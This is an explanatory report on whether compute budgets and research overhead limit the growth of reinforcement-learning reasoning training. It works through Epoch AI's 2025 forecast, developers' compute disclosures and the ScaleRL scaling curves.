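# Compute limits and research costs as constraints on the improvement of reasoning models

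## What are reasoning models, and what would it mean for compute or research costs to limit them?

A reasoning model is a language model that produces a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Early examples such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better than older models at mathematics and programming. Their developers got these gains by adding a second training stage to ordinary language models, which at first used comparatively little compute, or computing work. They then enlarged that stage very quickly. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times the training compute of o1, which it had released four months earlier. Growth at that pace may be limited if a developer's total compute grows too slowly to sustain it, or if the research behind each finished model uses too much of that compute.

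### The two stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After every batch of predictions, the training program changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no particular skill at long problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, notes in a primer that models like the original GPT-4 gained little from simply being told to think for longer.

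In the second stage, reasoning training, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. This is called reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for correct final answers, not for the quality of the steps in between, yet the model learned to write long, useful chains of reasoning. The method works best where attempts can be checked quickly. A proof assistant can verify a proof automatically, but a robot arm may need several minutes for one try at loading a dishwasher.

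In practice the stages are not sharply separated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "midtraining" stage of 950 billion tokens, heavy in code and science, which prepares the model for reinforcement learning. Other models wrote, solved or checked much of that material. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned first from reasoning chains that o3-mini had produced, and Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning then used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of pre-training. A small second stage can therefore still yield a good reasoning model if it builds on the output of someone else's larger one. This makes it hard to infer a developer's compute from its benchmark scores.

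### One step of reasoning training

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical reinforcement learning setup. In each step, the program draws 48 mathematics problems and the model attempts each one 16 times, for a total of 768 attempts. Each attempt can use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution, so one step can generate up to about 11 million tokens.

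A grader then gives each attempt a score r. What matters for learning is how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (r − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, with a cap on how strongly a single update can push these probabilities. It then sends the new weights back to the chips that generate attempts, and the next step begins.

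If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem despite generating every attempt in full. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) call such a group degenerate in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. A developer therefore needs problems near the limit of what the model can do, and harder ones as the model improves.

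### Why generation takes most of the time

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. For a model with N active weights, producing a token takes roughly 2N FLOP and learning from it takes roughly 6N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses these figures to estimate that a step of reasoning training takes 8N FLOP per generated token, or 10N if a second, reference copy of the model also processes the text. Generating the tokens is inference, which means running a model to produce output. By this estimate, it accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, or a fifth when a reference copy is used.

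Generating answers still takes most of the chips' time. Gholipour and colleagues collect measurements showing that it took about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time for a step, though in their own tests with shorter answers it took 49% and 58%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights.

Memory is the main reason chips run less efficiently when a model generates text than in pre-training. In pre-training, the whole text is already available, so a chip can load a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens in parallel. When generating text, a model must finish each token before starting the next, and for each one the chip must fetch the weights again, along with its stored record of the text so far. This leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. *Think Before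 You Grid-Search* (2026) gives an example with 64 simultaneous outputs on Nvidia's H20 chip. The job needs about 11 FLOP for every byte fetched, but the chip could do 74 in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Even with the memory connection 80% busy, the chip therefore reaches only 12% of its peak arithmetic speed.

Uneven lengths also waste compute. If every attempt must finish before the update starts, chips sit idle while the longest ones run. In the workloads that *BatchGen* (2026) examines, between 30% and 80% of generation time passed with eight or fewer attempts still running, each already past 40,000 tokens. That left at most one attempt for every two chips. Khatri and colleagues reduced this waste by splitting their chips into generators and trainers that work at the same time. Training then reached about the same final performance with less compute. However, this means some attempts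 come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and a large enough lag distorts the update.

### From dollars to FLOP

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it as the model's observed FLOP per second divided by the combined peak of all the chips in use. Epoch AI says 30–40% is typical for large training runs but warns that the figure may differ for reasoning training.

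Suppose that generation takes 70% of a step's time and the update 30%, on the same chips. Generation does 2N of arithmetic in its 70% and the update does 6N in its 30%, so the chips calculate about seven times as fast during the update. If the update reaches 40% utilisation, generation reaches less than 6%, and the step averages 16%. The split varies widely between systems, so these figures are only illustrative. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning inference, assumes a much higher 30% utilisation for generation on Nvidia's H100 chip.

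*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports what H100s rented for in actual transactions in mid-October 2026. At that price, $1 million buys about 365,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 billion chip-seconds. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the money buys 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 2.1 × 10²³ at the illustration's 16%. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, it would buy about a fifth fewer chip-hours. Any conversion between dollars and FLOP thus depends on the rental price and the utilisation, and errors in the two can easily combine to put the result off by a factor of two.

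For comparison, Nvidia disclosed using 140,000 H100-hours for the reasoning training of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of any kind had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. The $1 million budget buys about two and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less compute than those runs used. Fourfold growth is 0.6 of an order of magnitude.

### What a developer does with its compute

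A developer uses some of its compute to serve customers and some for final training runs, which include all the training stages that produce a released model. The remainder goes to other development work, which consists of running experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned share sale, partly discloses how the company divides its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that, of the $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving paying customers, perhaps another 7% to free access, and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. A year earlier, at most 44% went to paying customers and about 52% to training,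 research and internal use. Epoch AI's primer had argued that developers would split compute roughly equally between development and serving users. At Anthropic the two shares are still within a factor of three, but the gap has widened in favour of development.

These figures do not list final training runs separately, so they leave out research overhead, the most important number for the second limit. Research overhead is development compute divided by the compute used for final training runs. A developer that spends $6 billion on development compute, including $1.5 billion on final runs, has an overhead of 4. Final runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute, according to the title of a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The ratio does not include salaries.

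### The two limits

The pieces fit together in one line. Write C for a developer's total compute over some period, d for the share that goes to development, h for research overhead, and r for the share of the final runs that consists of reasoning training. The reasoning training that ends up in released models is then

R = C × d × r ÷ h

The first proposed limit is that C grows too slowly. Early on, R could grow much faster than C because r was tiny. A stage that takes up 1% of the final runs can grow fiftyfold by rising to 50%, without any new chips. After that it can at most double, and the share for development has a similar ceiling. Once both shares stop rising, and if h stays constant, reasoning training grows only as fast as total compute. Epoch AI reasoned this way in 2025 when it forecast that growth would fall from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year. Josh You (2026),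 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at threefold a year. Growth in total compute is hard to speed up at the present scale. Epoch AI points out that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so much faster growth would require dramatic economic changes.

The second limit concerns h. Developers may need to run many parallel experiments to find out which problems, graders and training methods work, and these experiments all share the same budget. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, used more than 400,000 chip-hours on a study whose largest run took 100,000.

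A constant overhead of 5 makes the final runs five times smaller than they would be if all development compute went into them. If compute grows fourfold a year, this delays the final runs by about 14 months but doesn't change their growth rate afterwards. If the overhead instead doubles every year, the same growth in compute makes the final runs grow only twofold a year, and the shortfall increases each year. Epoch AI's forecast allowed for a persistent overhead but guessed that research costs would come closer to the direct cost of training as the method matured.

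### When a limit binds

A constraint is binding if loosening it would speed up progress. Compute is binding, for example, if doubling a developer's chips and changing nothing else would make its models improve faster. A developer that had run out of suitable training problems would gain little from the extra chips. Its compute would still be limited, but the binding constraint would be the shortage of problems. The binding constraint can also change, since a developer that adds enough chips may run short of good problems, and vice versa.

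People in the industry say that compute limits progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* quotes Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, as calling finding enough of it "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". He is in a good position to know, although it is also his job to obtain more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that financing is unlikely to be the company's immediate obstacle.

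Rental prices also suggest that chips are scarce. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that H100 rents have risen 35% since January 2026 and that even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than at the start of the year. But customers' demand for existing models could be enough to cause high rents. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Such a shortage slows the improvement of models only if serving customers takes compute away from development, or if development would have used more chips than it could get. The share Anthropic devotes to serving customers has fallen, which is some evidence against the first possibility but doesn't settle the second.

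A binding limit would not necessarily stop improvement. Published curves for o1 and R1 suggest that, over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reasoning training adds a roughly equal amount to test scores. If reasoning training grows tenfold every four months, scores rise by that amount every four months. If growth slows to fourfold a year, the same gain takes about 20 months, so improvement from this source continues at a fifth of its former rate. Overall progress would slow by less if better algorithms or data contributed much of the earlier gains, which Epoch AI considers possible.

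## Why was reasoning training expected to slow by 2026, and what has happened to its compute since?

In May 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, argued that reasoning training could keep growing tenfold every few months for only about another year. He reasoned from three premises:

1. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the compute it had used for o1, and released it four months later.
2. The compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year.
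3. Reasoning training is part of a training run, and a part cannot outgrow the whole for long.

Josh You therefore expected growth in reasoning training compute to slow to about fourfold a year once reasoning training made up most of the training run. He thought this would happen "perhaps within a year" of his writing, and that progress in reasoning models may slow afterward. He also thought growth could stall earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems.

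The third premise is hard to dispute. The date of the slowdown depends on the two growth rates and on how large reasoning training already was in early 2025, and the evidence for these is much weaker.

### The tenfold step from o1 to o3

The tenfold figure comes from a chart OpenAI showed in the livestream announcing o3. The chart plots scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute, and it places the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what kind of compute the axis measures.

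Josh You inferred that the chart's compute axis measures reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about 10,000 times less compute than o3, yet it scored around 25%. A model with so little total compute, including pre-training, could hardly have scored that well. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on top of mostly unfinished pre-training, which would make little sense.

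This inference seems right, but it leaves open whether OpenAI counts compute in FLOP or chip-hours. Generating attempts takes a small part of the arithmetic but most of the chips' time, so if o3's attempts were longer than o1's, chip-hours could have grown by a different factor than FLOP. One comparison between two models is also weak evidence for a growth rate. The models were released four months apart, but the time between their training runs may have been different.

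### How large reasoning training was in early 2025

OpenAI published no absolute compute figure for either model, so Josh You looked at comparable models, mainly DeepSeek-R1, which had benchmark scores very similar to o1's. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, cost about $1 million and required the model to generate about 2 trillion tokens. That much compute would be about 20% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3.

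R1 may be a poor guide to o1's training compute. OpenAI charged much more to run o1 than DeepSeek did to run R1, which suggests that o1 is a larger model and used more FLOP per token in training. DeepSeek also had fewer chips, so it had more reason to train efficiently. But OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and may have been more efficient than DeepSeek.

Nvidia was one of two other developers that had published enough detail to estimate the compute used for reasoning training. Its reinforcement learning stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI has elsewhere assumed only 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, which would give between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Under either assumption, the stage used less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta had used to train the original base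 model, Llama 3.1 405B.

Josh You estimated that this training stage used about 460 million tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning (90 training steps × 64 problems × 8 attempts per problem × 10,000 tokens per attempt). At 6 FLOP per weight per token, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 14 billion weights. He read the 10,000 tokens off the middle of a graph, so the true average may differ. Even at twice that length, the stage would have stayed below 10²⁰ FLOP, several thousand times less than the estimate for R1.

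Neither model provides much evidence about o1 or o3. Like Phi-4-reasoning, Nvidia's model was first trained on reasoning chains from another developer's model, in this case R1, and a developer trying to surpass every other model can't do that.

The last piece of evidence was a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", he wrote of reinforcement learning, and he said companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. Hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so Josh You concluded that reasoning training was still well below that level. Josh You wasn't sure whether Amodei had particular models in mind, and Amodei could presumably only guess at other companies' spending. But Amodei knew Anthropic's own spending, and he wrote that all developers were spending little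 on this stage.

Josh You judged that o1, and most likely o3, used less compute for reasoning training than the largest training runs of the time used in total, though probably not many orders of magnitude less.

### Why two figures for DeepSeek differ by a factor of five

Khatri and colleagues give a much lower figure for DeepSeek. They report that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. R1-Zero is a sister model of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. The percentage is a ratio of chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the pre-training total as 2.664 million H800-hours.

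The 20% figure refers to FLOP and the 3.75% figure to chip-hours, and converting both to FLOP widens the gap between them. Epoch AI puts V3's pre-training at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak speed. At the 5–20% of peak that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours yield between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6–2.4% of pre-training. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, well short of the 6 × 10²³ that would be 20% of pre-training.

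Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, at about 6 FLOP per active weight and token. Reinforcement learning takes 8 to 10 FLOP per weight for each generated token, so 2 trillion tokens would cost 18–23% as much as pre-training. This matches the estimate of 20%. However, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives settings for R1-Zero that rule out anything like 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, and capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. If every attempt had reached its cap, the total would have been

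8,200 × 512 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 512 × 65,536 ≈ 0.21 trillion tokens

This is about a tenth of the estimate. At 10 FLOP per weight per token, it comes to 2.4% of pre-training, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which agrees with the upper end of the range calculated from chip-hours. The real figure must be lower, because many attempts ended well before the cap.

R1 is a different model from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek trained it in two rounds of reinforcement learning with a round of imitation learning in between. The second round had 1,700 steps. For R1 to have generated 2 trillion tokens, the first round would have needed more than 100,000 steps, about ten times as many as R1-Zero had, even if every attempt had run to full length. The estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP is therefore probably too high by roughly a factor of ten.

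At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek uses in its V3 report, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost about $200,000, which is between the two amounts Amodei mentioned. It also took far more compute than all of V3's post-training (everything after pre-training), for which DeepSeek had used only 5,000 chip-hours.

### How long the gap would take to close

When Josh You wrote, the largest training runs used a little over 10²⁶ FLOP. He took 6 × 10²³ as a rough size for reasoning training, which is smaller by a factor of about 170, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. If reasoning training grows tenfold every four months, it gains 3 orders of magnitude a year, while the largest runs gain 0.6 if they grow fourfold a year. The gap then shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year and closes in 2.2 ÷ 2.4 years, or about 11 months.

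The table shows how many months it would take for reasoning training to use as much compute as the largest training run, for three starting points and three growth rates. In each case, the largest run starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold a year.

| Reasoning training at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10²² FLOP (upper bound for R1-Zero) | 11 | 16 | 21 |
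| 6 × 10²³ FLOP (estimate for R1) | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (o3, if o1 used as much as the R1 estimate) | 4 | 6 | 8 |

An error in the estimated starting size changes the forecast little. At tenfold growth every four months, a tenfold error shifts the date by only five months. The R1 estimate is probably much too high, but correcting it moves the forecast only from spring to autumn 2026.

The assumed growth rate matters far more. If reasoning training had grown tenfold a year instead of tenfold every four months, the gap would have taken more than five years to close. The forecast is therefore mostly a claim about what happens if developers repeat the step from o1 to o3 several times in quick succession, and Josh You himself stated it conditionally.

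The calculation also compares a reasoning stage at one company with the largest training run at another. DeepSeek had never done a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the 20% estimate is right, reasoning training already made up a sixth of R1's combined total, so DeepSeek could have enlarged it at most sixfold without a bigger run. The limit was about fortyfold or more if the figures for R1-Zero are used instead. Only the few developers with the most chips had room to scale up reasoning training by 2.2 orders of magnitude.

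All of these growth rates refer to compute. Tenfold growth in compute doesn't mean that a model becomes ten times better, and a fall to fourfold growth doesn't by itself show how much smaller the gains will be. The headline and opening of TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) presented a forecast about compute as one about advances in the models and changed "may slow" to "will slow", although the article later quoted the original wording. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* distinguished compute from advances in the models and applied both growth rates to compute.

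### What xAI disclosed about Grok 4

The first test of the forecast came two months later, in July 2025, when xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". The run used over an order of magnitude more compute than before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. xAI had released Grok 3 in February, so this second tenfold increase took about five months. It makes the forecast's growth rate seem less peculiar to OpenAI.

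If xAI's reasoning training had reached the scale of pre-training, the company had reached the limit almost immediately, and another tenfold increase in reasoning compute would require a much larger training run.

But xAI gave no figure in FLOP or chip-hours, and "pretraining scale" could refer to either. If xAI spent equal chip-hours on both stages, with the utilisation that Epoch AI assumes (15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning), reinforcement learning could have used anywhere from one-seventh to four-thirds as many FLOP as pre-training. The argument about limits would still hold with equal chip-hours, since a developer runs out of chips and time rather than FLOP. But this uncertainty makes comparisons with R1 or o1 in FLOP unreliable.

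According to the announcement, new infrastructure and algorithms also made training six times as compute-efficient. It is unclear whether the tenfold increase refers to raw compute or already includes some of this gain.

Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. The estimate relies on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, at 5–20% utilisation, that stage took between 2 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If o3 used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in spring 2025, tenfold growth every four months would have reached about 3 × 10²⁵ by July. Grok 4 fits that predicted growth, but both figures depend on several guesses.

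### What Cursor disclosed about its Composer models

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) that it had scaled reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1 a few months earlier. It spent more compute on post-training, which includes reasoning training, than had gone into pre-training the base model.

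Three months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". The share for reinforcement learning alone must be lower, but Cursor doesn't report it separately. Even if the whole 85% were reinforcement learning, raising its share to 100% of the same total would increase its compute by less than a fifth.

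Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, using ten times the total compute. This fits the argument well, because when the later stages already use most of a run's compute, a large increase in those stages requires a larger run. Cursor may have other reasons, such as ending its reliance on another company's base model.

These disclosures show that developers can usefully put more compute into post-training than into pre-training, but not that the leading developers have reached that point. Cursor started from models whose pre-training may have used far less compute than the largest runs of the time, and it hasn't published the absolute amounts. It can also still multiply its compute by ten by gaining access to a partner's data centre, which a company that already uses a large part of the world's chips cannot do.

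Other statements from 2026 indicate that compute for reasoning training has increased, but not by how much. Xiaomi says it improved the programming ability of MiMo-V2.5-Pro by scaling post-training compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that major gains were coming from larger reinforcement learning runs and that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling them.

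### How the largest training runs have grown

The argument also depends on the ceiling, which rises with the compute used for whole training runs. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI now estimates that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Using fivefold instead of Josh You's fourfold would delay the point when reasoning training reaches the ceiling by less than a month.

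As of July 2026, the largest run in those data was still Grok 4, then a year old, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the starting ceiling were that high instead of 10²⁶ FLOP, closing the gap from the R1 estimate would take 15 months rather than 11. The Grok 4 compute estimate is rough, because it matches Epoch AI's 246 million chip-hours only if the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is implausibly high for a run with so much reinforcement learning. Much of the work may have used 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

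Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would lead to a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. No such run appears in the data, but one may have taken place, because Epoch AI can only list models it has enough information to estimate. The ceiling for 2026 is therefore extrapolated rather than measured.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The trend in the largest runs is also a poor guide to the compute used to train the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a more than fiftyfold increase over that period.

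GPT-5 is the clearest break from OpenAI's usual pattern of increasing training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue this pattern. OpenAI hasn't published compute figures for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, and considers this ordering very likely.

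Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got more from enlarging post-training than from enlarging pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers had typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old methods would need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training under the new ones. The tenfold reduction is a rough average from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

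OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI believes OpenAI lacked the time, data and experimental compute to do so. Post-training a larger model requires more tests, each test takes longer, and developers need time to design and collect good training problems. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and had regarded this as a disaster.

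In the illustration, reasoning training rises from 1% of the total to 9% although the developer spends no more on it, so part of the convergence can come from pre-training getting smaller. The developer that now spends $22 million could still return to spending $200 million, mostly on reasoning training, and increase that stage almost a hundredfold without exceeding its previous budget.

Final training runs may have even more room to grow than this. Epoch AI estimates, from projections reported by The Information, that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run for GPT-5 got smaller while the budget it came from nearly doubled. A company in that position can make its final runs grow faster than its total compute for some time by moving chips from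 experiments to the final run. Final runs can't outgrow the developer's entire compute, but they were a small part of it.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It predicted that GPT-6, then unreleased, would probably be trained with more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would learn to scale post-training and was bringing many more chips online. But it said that a shortage of good pre-training data or of environments (automatically graded tasks on which models practise) might limit training runs for longer.

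### Has reasoning training caught up?

In the same article, published in September 2025, Epoch AI again estimated that post-training was growing by up to tenfold every four months, and said this probably couldn't continue for much more than a year. That put the expected limit in autumn 2026 or somewhat later, whereas in May it had been about spring 2026. Both dates were loose enough that they hardly conflict, but the change shows how easily the forecast can move when nobody outside the companies knows the starting point.

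Reasoning training compute has almost certainly stopped growing tenfold every four months. If o3 used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reasoning training in April 2025, eighteen months of growth at that pace would have taken the best models to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by October 2026. At the cost per FLOP implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, this one stage of training would cost nearly $190 billion for a single model. The cost would still be about $22 billion if R1-Zero's upper bound is closer to what o1 used and o3 used ten times that. By comparison, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on all of its compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Even with cheaper chips, the higher amount would be unaffordable, and a developer would be unlikely to spend the lower one.

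It is harder to establish whether reasoning training now uses as much compute as the rest of the training run. Cursor says its post-training overtook pre-training, but it hasn't disclosed the scale. xAI claimed something similar in July 2025 without making clear what unit it was comparing. The evidence on OpenAI is one tenfold increase and an outside estimate that GPT-5's total compute fell. DeepSeek published precise chip-hours for R1-Zero, but that model dates from January 2025. Epoch AI calls the data on the scaling of reinforcement learning thin.

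Confirming the forecast would require figures for both reasoning-training compute and total training compute across at least three successive models from one leading developer. Reasoning compute would have to grow tenfold between models at first, then only as fast as total compute once it made up a large part of that total. No such series is public for xAI or OpenAI, the two companies whose tenfold increases support the forecast.

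Growth could also have slowed for other reasons. Epoch AI suspected in 2025 that developers already couldn't build environments fast enough for post-training to grow more than tenfold every four months. By Epoch's account, OpenAI had done larger training runs before GPT-5 but held back on that model because it lacked data and experiments. If such shortages slowed reasoning training, its compute may have levelled off below the ceiling, and could grow quickly again once developers have more problems to train on.

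The ceiling may also have risen faster than Josh You assumed. In 2026 he wrote, again for Epoch AI, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute was growing faster than the world's total, because the leading developers still used only part of the world's AI chips. As long as they can keep increasing their share, their training runs can grow faster than chip production.

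## How much improvement does more reasoning training buy?

A compute limit slows the growth of reasoning training, and how much this matters depends on how much each tenfold increase in training improves the model. If growth slows from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year, a developer gets 0.6 tenfold increases a year instead of three. If each increase adds 15 percentage points to a test score, the developer misses out on 36 points a year, or on all the points left on the test if there are fewer than 36. If each adds 2 points, it misses out on about 5, and compute is probably not what limits its progress.

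Researchers have published full training curves for small open models, but most of the public evidence for the leading models comes from a few OpenAI charts.

### The ScaleRL curve

The most detailed curves come from Khatri and colleagues, who published their study in October 2025 and call their training recipe ScaleRL. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. After an initial phase, the scores followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

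R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

- C is the compute spent on reasoning training, in chip-hours.
- R(C) is the pass rate after that much training: the share of attempts at the held-out problems that are correct.
- R₀ is the pass rate from which the curve starts.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A.
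- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems by one method. In these experiments, more compute meant more passes through the same roughly 52,000 problems.

For the study's largest run on this model, the fit gives A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 chip-hours. After 5,000 chip-hours, the model has achieved 1 ÷ (1 + (10,909 ÷ 5,000)^1.70) = 21% of the available gain. It reaches 46% at 10,000 chip-hours, 74% at 20,000, 90% at 40,000, 97% at 80,000 and 99% at 160,000. The first two doublings each add more than a quarter of the total gain, while the last adds about a fiftieth.

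Suppose the model started with a pass rate of 25%. Increasing training from 5,000 to 50,000 chip-hours raises the pass rate from 33% to 62%, but another tenfold increase, to 500,000, raises it only to 64%. At that point, a developer gains almost nothing from more compute of the same kind and has to find a way to raise the ceiling.

### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes to the training method one at a time. Some raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model get near its ceiling with less compute.

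Calculating the model's final layer at 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the weights run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. Higher precision reduces this mismatch. Replacing the DAPO loss function, the formula that turns scores into weight changes, with CISPO also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Under DAPO, the model stops learning from a token once its probability has moved past a cap, while CISPO limits the token's influence but lets the model keep learning from it. Changing how the program scales the advantages made little difference to the ceiling, and letting generators and trainers work at the same time mostly saved compute.

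This distinction became less clear when the researchers took the finished recipe, undid one choice at a time, and trained each variant for 16,000 chip-hours. The variants, including the one with the old loss function, had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Several of the choices probably prevent the same instabilities, so undoing only one does little harm.

Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model raised the ceiling even with the full recipe:

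| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (chip-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

With longer answers, the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling, but it eventually overtook the standard run. A developer that compared the two settings using little compute would choose the one that ends up worse. Llama 4 Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reasoning-training compute, so the gain from reasoning training depends partly on how much the developer invested in the base model.

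### How well small runs predicted large ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely.

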